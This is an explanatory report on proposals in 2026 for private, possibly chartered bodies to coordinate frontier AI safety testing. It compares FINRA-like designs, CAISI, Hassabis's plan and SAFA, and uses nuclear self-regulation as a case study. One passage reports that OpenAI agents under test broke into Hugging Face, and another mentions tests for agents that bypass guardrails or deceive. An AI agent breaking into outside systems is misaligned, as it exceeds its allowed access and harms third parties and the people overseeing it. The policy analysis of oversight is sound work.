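# Private bodies chartered by law to coordinate AI safety testing without government money

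## What a privately run, legally chartered body is

A chartered private body is a privately run organisation that has duties and powers under a law. Its staff are not civil servants, and it signs its own contracts and keeps its own accounts, but a company that defies it may be breaking the law. The law that creates such a body, or formally recognises an existing one, is its statutory charter. The United States has used this arrangement since the 1930s, when Congress allowed associations of stockbrokers to register with a federal agency and discipline their own members.

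Several 2026 proposals would make a private body responsible for testing the safety of AI models. One comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; another is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning. In a safety test, evaluators give a model a task, such as breaking into a computer system or explaining how to synthesize a toxic chemical, and record how far it gets and whether it refuses. A testing body would write the test methods, run the tests or commission others to run them at several frontier developers (the few companies that train the most capable models), and report the results. Whether a private body could do this as well as a government agency depends a good deal on the kind of private body and the kind of agency it is compared with.

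### Five legal forms

American practice offers at least five ways to organise work of this sort. The table orders them roughly by their distance from government.

| Legal form | Example | Source of power | Source of money | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for cars | Statute; it issues binding rules and can order recalls | Mainly funds that Congress grants | Secretary of Transportation, Congress, courts |
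| Corporation created by statute | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | A levy, meaning a compulsory fee, on listed companies and brokers | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) registered under a statute | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers | The Securities Exchange Act, which obliges most brokers to join | Mainly fees from member firms | SEC |
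| Private standard-setter recognised by an agency | North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid | The Federal Power Act; its standards bind once the agency approves them | A levy on electricity suppliers, who pass it on to customers | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission |
| Purely voluntary industry body | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' reactors | Members' consent and pressure from fellow operators | Members' dues | Its own board; no agency approves its rules |

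The practical difference between the forms is what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. A carmaker that ignores a federal safety standard breaks the law. A broker that FINRA expels loses, in practice, the right to sell securities to the public, although FINRA is a private corporation. A nuclear operator that left INPO would offend its peers but break no law. The PCAOB, FINRA and NERC are private bodies whose power comes from statute, and an oversight agency approves each body's rules and can review its decisions.

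An organisation can fit more than one of these categories. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards, monitors compliance and can impose penalties, so it also fits the usual description of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body through which an industry sets and enforces rules on its own members, often under a government supervisor. The labels matter less than the powers the statute gives the body over companies that do not want to take part.

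### Private, chartered, and without government funding

The phrase "a private, chartered body without government funding" joins three properties that people often treat as one. They come apart quite easily.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is private but not chartered by law. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic let METR test models before release, and the labs it works with give it computing credits. No law requires the labs to continue doing this.

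Other private organisations depend on public money. The federal government funds research centres that non-profits and universities run on its behalf, including one that the non-profit MITRE operates for national security work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes such centres as outside assessors of the government's own AI testing standards. One of her reasons is that their agreements with sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. A chartered private body can also be federally funded. Congress created the Legal Services Corporation, which pays for legal aid, as a private non-profit in 1974 and has financed it from the federal budget. Conversely, a government body can run on private fees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is a bureau of the US Treasury,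 staffed by federal employees, and it covers its costs with fees from the banks it supervises.

Private status affects whom a body can hire and how fast it can act. A charter can give it power over companies that never agreed to its rules. Operating without government money protects it from budget fights in Congress, but it then needs another source of funding. A levy that companies owe by law is much more reliable than dues they can withhold after an unwelcome finding.

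### The four jobs of safety testing

Safety testing consists of four jobs: writing the test methods, running the tests, sharing the results, and acting on a bad result. One organisation can do all of them. The highway safety agency comes close, since it crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national standards (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). The jobs could also be split, with a testing body writing methods and running tests while an oversight agency decides what to do about a dangerous model. Much of the argument over the 2026 proposals is about how to divide these jobs.

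For AI, the government's share of the first two jobs has fallen mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards institute. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), around the time of an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, 2026).

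The government already shares the work of writing test methods with private firms. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed under a partnership with CAISI. The questions cover realistic tasks that could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), reported that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private because a model that has seen them in training can score well without having the skill being tested.

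Testing methods are still underdeveloped for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without a human prompt. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent got the right result, such as booking the correct flight, and so miss serious mistakes made along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

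CAISI has agreements with five developers to test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions help testers measure what a model can do, since a model that refuses to write an attack program reveals little about whether it could write one, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

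The office's scope is deliberately narrow. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Hatheway objects that this leaves out privacy and the integrity of information, and that an office that calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" is not an independent evaluator. According to the Associated Press, developers also test their own models and invite outside evaluators, but they can limit the evaluators' access and set aside their findings.

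CAISI used to publish assessments. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it in June 2026 to stop while agencies carried out a new executive order. The centre's page lists at least one exception, an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. The restriction may apply mainly to American models, though no official has publicly said so. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

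CAISI has no power to act on a bad result. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that CAISI's agreements with companies are not contracts, that companies can withdraw at any time, and that the office cannot compel disclosure or delay or block a release. A developer could discover a dangerous capability, decline to submit the model, and release it anyway.

The government as a whole has more power over AI models than its testing office, CAISI. In 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. But *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (Transformer, 2026) describes the Anthropic decision as the outcome of a contest among people the president listens to. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its evaluations apparently had little influence. The case suggests that good tests do not lead to good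 decisions by themselves, since no rule connected the government's test results to its legal power to restrict a model.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he did so after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks pressed him to drop it. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. The signed order allows up to 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

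Under the order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies first build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, then determines whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners. This release can come well before the public one. Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, but it leaves existing legal powers, including export control, unchanged.

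The order names the director of NIST among the officials to consult but does not name CAISI. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In a piece published by the Federation of American Scientists, Liu made a more structural criticism, that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error.

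The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but the public has not seen it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

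### Five yardsticks

CAISI as it stands is a low standard for judging a private body. It is fairer to compare the body with what a well-equipped agency would achieve. Five criteria cover most of that comparison: power to compel, secure funding, technical skill, the ability to handle secrets, and accountability to the public.

Power to compel means that the body can make an unwilling company hand over a model, and that someone can delay or restrict the model's release if the test results are bad. A company's willing cooperation is almost no evidence of this power. CAISI can only try to persuade a developer that has a commercial reason to refuse. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would make government review mandatory.

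Secure funding means enough money every year from a source that cannot cut it off in response to a finding. CAISI receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, while Transformer reports that the British institute receives almost six times as much as CAISI. By either estimate, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less than Britain on testing them.

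Technical skill is the ability to find what the developer missed. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Yet OpenAI's safety documents for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since CAISI may have given the companies findings that they did not publish. Keeping skilled people is also a problem. Hatheway reports that companies hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs, and politics has hurt CAISI as well as pay. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, his successor resigned within months, and the office had no permanent head in November 2026.

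A tester must be able to protect two kinds of secrets. It may need classified knowledge about weapons to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and it needs access to models that would be very valuable to a thief or a rival. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk. This is a serious objection to most private evaluators today, but private status does not prevent an organisation from handling secrets. The federally funded research centres that Liu recommends are private, and they already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts. A private tester needs a government sponsor willing to clear its staff and premises.

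Accountability to the public means outsiders can learn what the body did, challenge it, and get a bad decision reversed or a bad official replaced. Government agencies have an advantage because the Freedom of Information Act applies to them and generally not to private corporations. The Protect Democracy Project found that this advantage can shrink in practice. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political or industry pressure will skew CAISI's findings, while others think the closer tie could bring it more prominence and money.

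Accountability also conflicts with secrecy. No responsible tester would publish a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen, so the public cannot check that work directly. Someone with clearance and no stake in the result has to review it on the public's behalf, and a charter would have to name that reviewer, whether an oversight agency, an inspector general or a committee of Congress.

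## The industry-funded testing bodies proposed in 2026

Interest in a private testing body grew quickly in the summer of 2026, after the US government restricted two leading developers' models without a settled procedure. Demis Hassabis published a design in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another, and by September three companies were planning a body of their own.

### The restrictions of June 2026

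In June the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model, part of the GPT 5.6 release, at officials' request. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

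Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. In this case they barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. A company that sells access over the internet cannot easily check every user's nationality, which is probably why Anthropic took the models offline instead of filtering its customers. Export control law contains no safety test for AI models, so Anthropic could not return to the market by running a known set of tests and presenting the results.

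The White House had come close to setting up a regular procedure a few weeks earlier. Under the executive order that President Trump declined to sign in May, the National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations of frontier models. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that the Treasury would have organised information sharing between AI companies and the people who defend critical infrastructure. David Sacks began raising objections the night before the planned signing. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that he was concerned a voluntary review could one day become mandatory. Musk and Meta dispute reports that Musk and Zuckerberg also pressed Trump to drop the order, and say that each man spoke to him only after the decision.

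The version Trump signed leaves export controls unchanged, so a company that submits a model for review under it could still face a sudden restriction afterwards. Bloomberg's sources said Silicon Valley leaders were frustrated by the government's ad hoc approach.

Some officials had their own reasons to want a standing arrangement. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, and both he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were unhappy when Sacks got the May order scrapped. Two months later, Bessent was helping to develop the plan for a new AI regulator and Wiles was reviewing it.

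The June episode makes the companies' support for regulation more believable. A developer that expects the government to intervene has good reason to prefer a review of known length, which it can plan around. But this is only weak evidence that developers want strict tests, because clear but lenient rules would give them the same certainty.

### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

Hassabis published the most detailed of the designs on July 14 in the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He stopped running Google's AI work in August, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes him as DeepMind's chair, with plans to spend more time on policy.

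Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. Companies and countries are racing towards it, and he believes the models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. Because even experts disagree about what will happen, he argues for "cautious optimism", but he complains that the field is not taking enough time to be cautious. A review period before each release would provide a little more time, and would apply to every competitor at once.

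He proposes that the United States set up the body as a public-private partnership or an SRO under federal oversight, much like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. He does not say how many seats either group would have, who would appoint them, or whether the developers under review would also sit on the board. Industry would provide most of the money. He wants a large budget because the body would have to compete with AI companies for staff and because testing at scale takes a lot of computing power.

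The body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests with scores). A model that reached certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The rule would apply to open and closed models from any country, but less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body would raise or change the thresholds as models improved.

A threshold based on performance covers a small company that builds a very capable model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own regulatory framework applies to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. A small company with a dangerous model would be exempt. However, a company can work out whether it meets a financial threshold before it trains anything,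 whereas Hassabis's rules depend on benchmarks run on a finished model. Until submission is compulsory, the developer will normally run them.

The body's assessments would measure what a model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. For AI agents, Hassabis suggests testing for attempts to bypass safety guardrails and for signs of deception. He would also have the body check, for example, whether a developer watermarks AI-generated images and whether a model's reasoning appears in text that people can read. For tests involving national security, the body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories, the government-owned research centres that already do classified work on weapons.

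At first the body would write its tests in consultation with developers. Later it would build its own "held-out" tests, which developers never see and so cannot train their models to pass. A test written with developers' help becomes less informative the longer they have it. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter to begin with and retiring those that models have mastered. He also wants outside auditors to help with assessments and develop new ones.

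In the first stage of Hassabis's proposal, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. The June executive order sets the same maximum but counts back from the release to trusted partners. The body would also encourage the labs to publish technical details of their models, secure their systems, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. In the second stage, a frontier model would have to pass the assessment before its developer could deploy it in the US. Hassabis writes that this stage "could quickly follow" once the assessments have proved effective and robust.

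The move from the first stage to the second is the most important step in Hassabis's plan and the one he explains least. He does not say who would judge whether the tests work well enough, or what legal power would keep a failing model off the market. A private body cannot give itself that power, so Congress would have to pass a law or an agency would have to find the authority in an existing one. Sacks warned about this step in May, when he objected to a review that was entirely voluntary. Hassabis at least says openly that his plan leads to the second stage.

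A pass is also hard to define for a test of hacking skill, because the test measures capability and a high score is a warning. If a high score meant failure, the body would keep the most capable models off the market, including ones that help defenders find security flaws in their own systems. The pass mark would more sensibly apply to a model's safeguards, such as how hard it is for an attacker to get the released version to help. Someone then has to decide how much protection is enough for a given level of capability. Technical experts can estimate the danger, but how much of it the public should accept is partly a political question, which is a good argument for giving the final decision to an oversight agency.

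Hassabis adds that the body could become stricter if the situation demanded it, and could even coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) prominently reported this power, which goes well beyond testing. FINRA disciplines individual firms, but it does not tell the whole brokerage industry to do less business. Hassabis does not say who would order a slowdown or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

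The review also comes late in a model's development. In July, while OpenAI was testing a group of its agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. A review in the last 30 days before release would not address such an incident, because the danger arose inside the company. The body would need rules on how developers test and use unreleased models, but the essay has little on this beyond encouragement to keep internal systems secure.

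Hassabis had discussed the plan with the White House, European officials and rival labs, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Musk all praised it. Hassabis also hopes it will lead to shared international standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* doubts this, because allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set the standard. It considers the FINRA model a reasonable choice, and sees the unsettled details, such as whether the body has guaranteed access to models, as the harder problem. It proposes separating the writing of safety specifications from both the testing and the industry's money.

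### The proposal from the Treasury

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan. It would create an independent AI regulator that reported to the SEC, which also supervises FINRA. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the plan could still change, and one said Trump had not yet reviewed it.

The sources did not make clear whether the regulator would be private. They called it an independent regulatory agency, which usually means a part of the government, but likened it to FINRA, which is a private corporation. By August the plan seems to have been for a private body. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order calling for an SRO for companies that produce state-of-the-art models.

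The SEC is a surprising supervisor for AI safety because its job is to protect investors and keep securities markets fair. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies when the plan surfaced, although both were considering selling shares to the public. The SEC's main qualification is that it has supervised private regulators for decades, so it knows how to review their rules and hear appeals against their decisions. It has no comparable experience in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and would have to hire experts or rely on those of another agency.

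The Securities Exchange Act requires most brokers to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO), but no statute requires AI developers to join a testing body. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot by itself require a private company to join an SRO or pay its fees. An order could have started a voluntary body and asked the SEC to advise it, but only Congress could have given that body FINRA's powers.

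Unlike Hassabis's plan, this one also gave the financial industry a say. The sources told Bloomberg it would let both Wall Street and Silicon Valley play a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking and do not profit from an early model release, so they might well push for demanding cyber tests. They have much less at stake in tests for biological weapons or deceptive behaviour, and no one seems to have proposed giving hospitals or public health bodies a similar say.

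When the plan became public, Bloomberg could not determine which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it, or how far the SEC's role would extend.

Officials sped up their work in July after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American ones and fuelled a fall in AI-related shares. They wanted to give American companies more clarity. But Sacks responded to Kimi K3 by saying that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

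The draft order then stalled, and reports give different but compatible reasons. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, in person or through his staff. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, mentions the advice but not how he gave it. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took any further part.

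### SAFA, the companies' own body

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on September 13 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun their discussions before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

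On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body's tentative name, SAFA, and reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Nearly everything known about its design comes from this one report, which relies on unnamed sources. OpenAI's public statement confirms the joint work but not the details, which could easily have changed since.

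SAFA would support tests by outside organisations before a model's release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also set common standards so that outsiders could check whether companies keep their existing promises. If a developer has promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities, for instance, a standard would specify which tests count and when the developer has to run them. SAFA would also certify auditors, which would give it considerable influence over the small market for independent evaluation, since an evaluator without its certificate might struggle to find work.

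The group planning SAFA had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, already does some of this work. Members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and some wanted tests in addition to the government's. They had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. If SAFA leaves the testing to others, it will mainly write standards and certify the people who apply them. That is a smaller job than the one Hassabis described and would need far less computing power.

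The planners were also discussing who might lead the body. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House, about becoming chief executive, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor David Friedberg were also on the list for senior posts. For scientific adviser, the planners considered Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. 李 cautions that the companies had not formally approached everyone on the list and that some may no longer be under consideration.

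The list suggests that the companies wanted people whom both political parties and safety researchers would trust. It also shows how few people are qualified. Barnes's organisation could need certification from the body she advised, and Christiano has a formal role at one of the companies whose models SAFA would cover.

It was also unclear which companies would take part. As in Hassabis's plan, SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models reached the thresholds. Meta rejects industry-wide coordination, and the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". An unwilling company could ignore SAFA's view that its model needed testing.

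Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. SAFA's planners apparently want a stronger body that can take part directly in testing and evaluation. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions in response to public worry. The objection has some force until the companies announce what SAFA can do to a member that breaks its rules. Stan found no account of its enforcement powers.

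### The three designs compared

| | Hassabis's standards body | Treasury proposal | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None named; the compulsory stage would need a legal power to bar models from the market | Draft executive order, which stalled; FINRA's powers would need a statute | None reported; an agreement among companies |
| Supervisor | The federal government, through an agency he does not name | SEC | None |
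| Money | Mostly industry | Undecided | Not disclosed; presumably the founding companies |
| Is joining compulsory? | No at first; later a condition of deployment in the US | Not known | No; membership rules undecided |
| Consequence of a failed test | None stated at first; later, no US deployment | Not known | None reported |

None of these bodies has a statutory charter today. Hassabis's design would need one, or something very close to it, by its second stage. The Treasury's would need one to work like FINRA. SAFA, as reported, would be an association of companies without a charter, and no feature described in published accounts would require one.

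The companies reportedly based SAFA on FINRA. SAFA would copy FINRA's industry funding but not its supervisor or compulsory membership, which would make it more like INPO, the nuclear operators' voluntary body, than FINRA.

If a SAFA test found that a member's new model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the member decided to release it anyway, SAFA could try to persuade the company not to, publish the finding if its rules allowed that, or expel the company. An expelled company could keep selling the model and would no longer have to submit the next one, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA loses most of its business. Because no agency would supervise SAFA, a small developer that thought SAFA had written a standard to suit its larger rivals would have to complain publicly or go to court.

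SAFA could still be a first step towards a chartered body. It resembles the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan, except that it lacks federal oversight, and a law can recognise an existing private organisation. Two or three years of working tests would also give Congress a record to judge. But the companies might present SAFA as a reason to do without a law, and its existence could make legislation seem less urgent.

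### The position in December 2026

The companies do not appear to have announced SAFA's launch, leadership or charter by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. The leading labs also signed a voluntary accord at the White House during that period.

Amodei, who heads one of SAFA's three founding companies, now wants more than a voluntary body. In a second essay, on November 30, he suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. He would also allow the government to block training or releases, and he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Sacks replied that such rules would amount to regulatory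 capture, since large labs can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups cannot.

No federal or state bill that would itself charter a private testing body seems to have appeared by that date, although Congress is considering several competing AI safety proposals. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company shared with members of Congress in the autumn, would instead require developers to submit to regular review by outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Baker Botts notes that only the department could act against a dangerous model, by asking a federal judge to halt it.

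## When rival companies police one another

Without a law behind SAFA, its founders would have to hold one another to their promises. Companies in nuclear power, chemicals and offshore drilling have tried to police themselves after disasters. Their results varied widely, and much of the difference seems to come from who checked the companies and what happened to those that cheated.

### The free-rider problem

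A serious accident at one company often hurts its competitors too, because voters and regulators react against the whole technology. Every company therefore benefits when one of them becomes more careful. But the careful company bears the full burden and gets only part of the benefit, so each would rather leave the effort to the others, which economists call free riding. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that a company can enjoy many of the benefits of an association without joining it.

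Joining does not solve the problem, because a member can still cheat. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists two difficulties besides free riding. Careless companies may join to benefit from the reputation of careful ones (adverse selection), and any member may become less careful once it has joined (moral hazard).

A company that considers only its own interest will take part honestly when

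*c ≤ pF + rD*

Here *c* is the cost of taking part, including sales the company loses through delay, *p* is the chance that someone finds a breach, and *F* is the penalty for the breach. *r* is how much the company's honest participation cuts the chance of an industry-wide shutdown, and *D* is what the company would lose in one.

In an invented example, honest participation costs a company $50 million, inspectors find one breach in five, and the penalty is $20 million. Honest participation also makes a shutdown, which would cost the company $5 billion, half a percentage point less likely. It therefore saves the company an expected $4 million in penalties and $25 million in shutdown losses. The total of $29 million is less than the $50 million cost, so the company cheats.

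If the industry has five such companies, the reduction in risk is worth 25 to each and 125 in total. The industry as a whole would gain from the company's spending of 50, but the company still does better by cheating. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Invented case | *c* | *pF* | *rD* | Value of honesty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.005 × 5,000 = 25 | 29 | Cheats |
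| Inspectors find every breach | 50 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 25 | 45 | Cheats |
| A cheat loses access to the market | 50 | 0.2 × 500 = 100 | 25 | 125 | Complies |
| The company has twice as much to lose | 50 | 4 | 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 | 54 | Complies |

Better inspections alone would not stop a company from cheating here, because a penalty of 20 is too small even if every breach is caught. If inspectors catch one breach in five, the penalty has to reach 125 before a company does better by being honest.

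Some large companies behave well without any penalty. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, give the example of DuPont, which has so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it gains from a safety programme even if smaller companies free-ride on it.

The inequality leaves out some forces that matter in real companies. Executives may care about safety for its own sake, or hate looking bad in front of their peers. Club members can also teach one another methods that save money, which lowers *c*. Some scholars think these forces can make self-regulation work without formal penalties, but many economists expect it to fail without penalties.

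### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that ran the country's other reactors stood to lose public support and face tougher regulation as a result, and they founded their voluntary institute, INPO, the same year. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because an accident at one operator could ruin the rest.

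INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants. In 2011, they covered 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that the institute has 300 staff and borrows about 60 more people from the industry. People from one utility can therefore help examine another's plants.

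After an inspection, INPO gives the operator a report card and recommendations. It also shows the ratings to the chief executives of its member companies, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that INPO relies mostly on this kind of peer pressure.

Two outside organisations make the pressure much harder to ignore. One is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL uses INPO's inspections to set premiums and sells policies only to INPO members, so an operator that left INPO would lose access to this insurance.

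INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can revoke a plant's licence. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO got the chief executive and chief operating officer of a plant owner fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

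Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) faced frequent inspections and penalties that could be very large. Taking part also cost them fairly little, because government regulation limited competition between utilities. A plant that shut down for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival with lower standards.

Shared risk alone had not led operators to police one another. Trout notes that in 1975 Congress had already arranged for all operators to share the excess losses from a major accident, with payments due only after it happened. The operators did not create a system of mutual inspection until four years later, after an accident showed them what they could lose.

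A shared reputation can lead rivals to hide a problem together. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that they abruptly settled out of court under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. An organization set up to protect an industry's reputation may find it easier to hide a failure than to prevent the next one.

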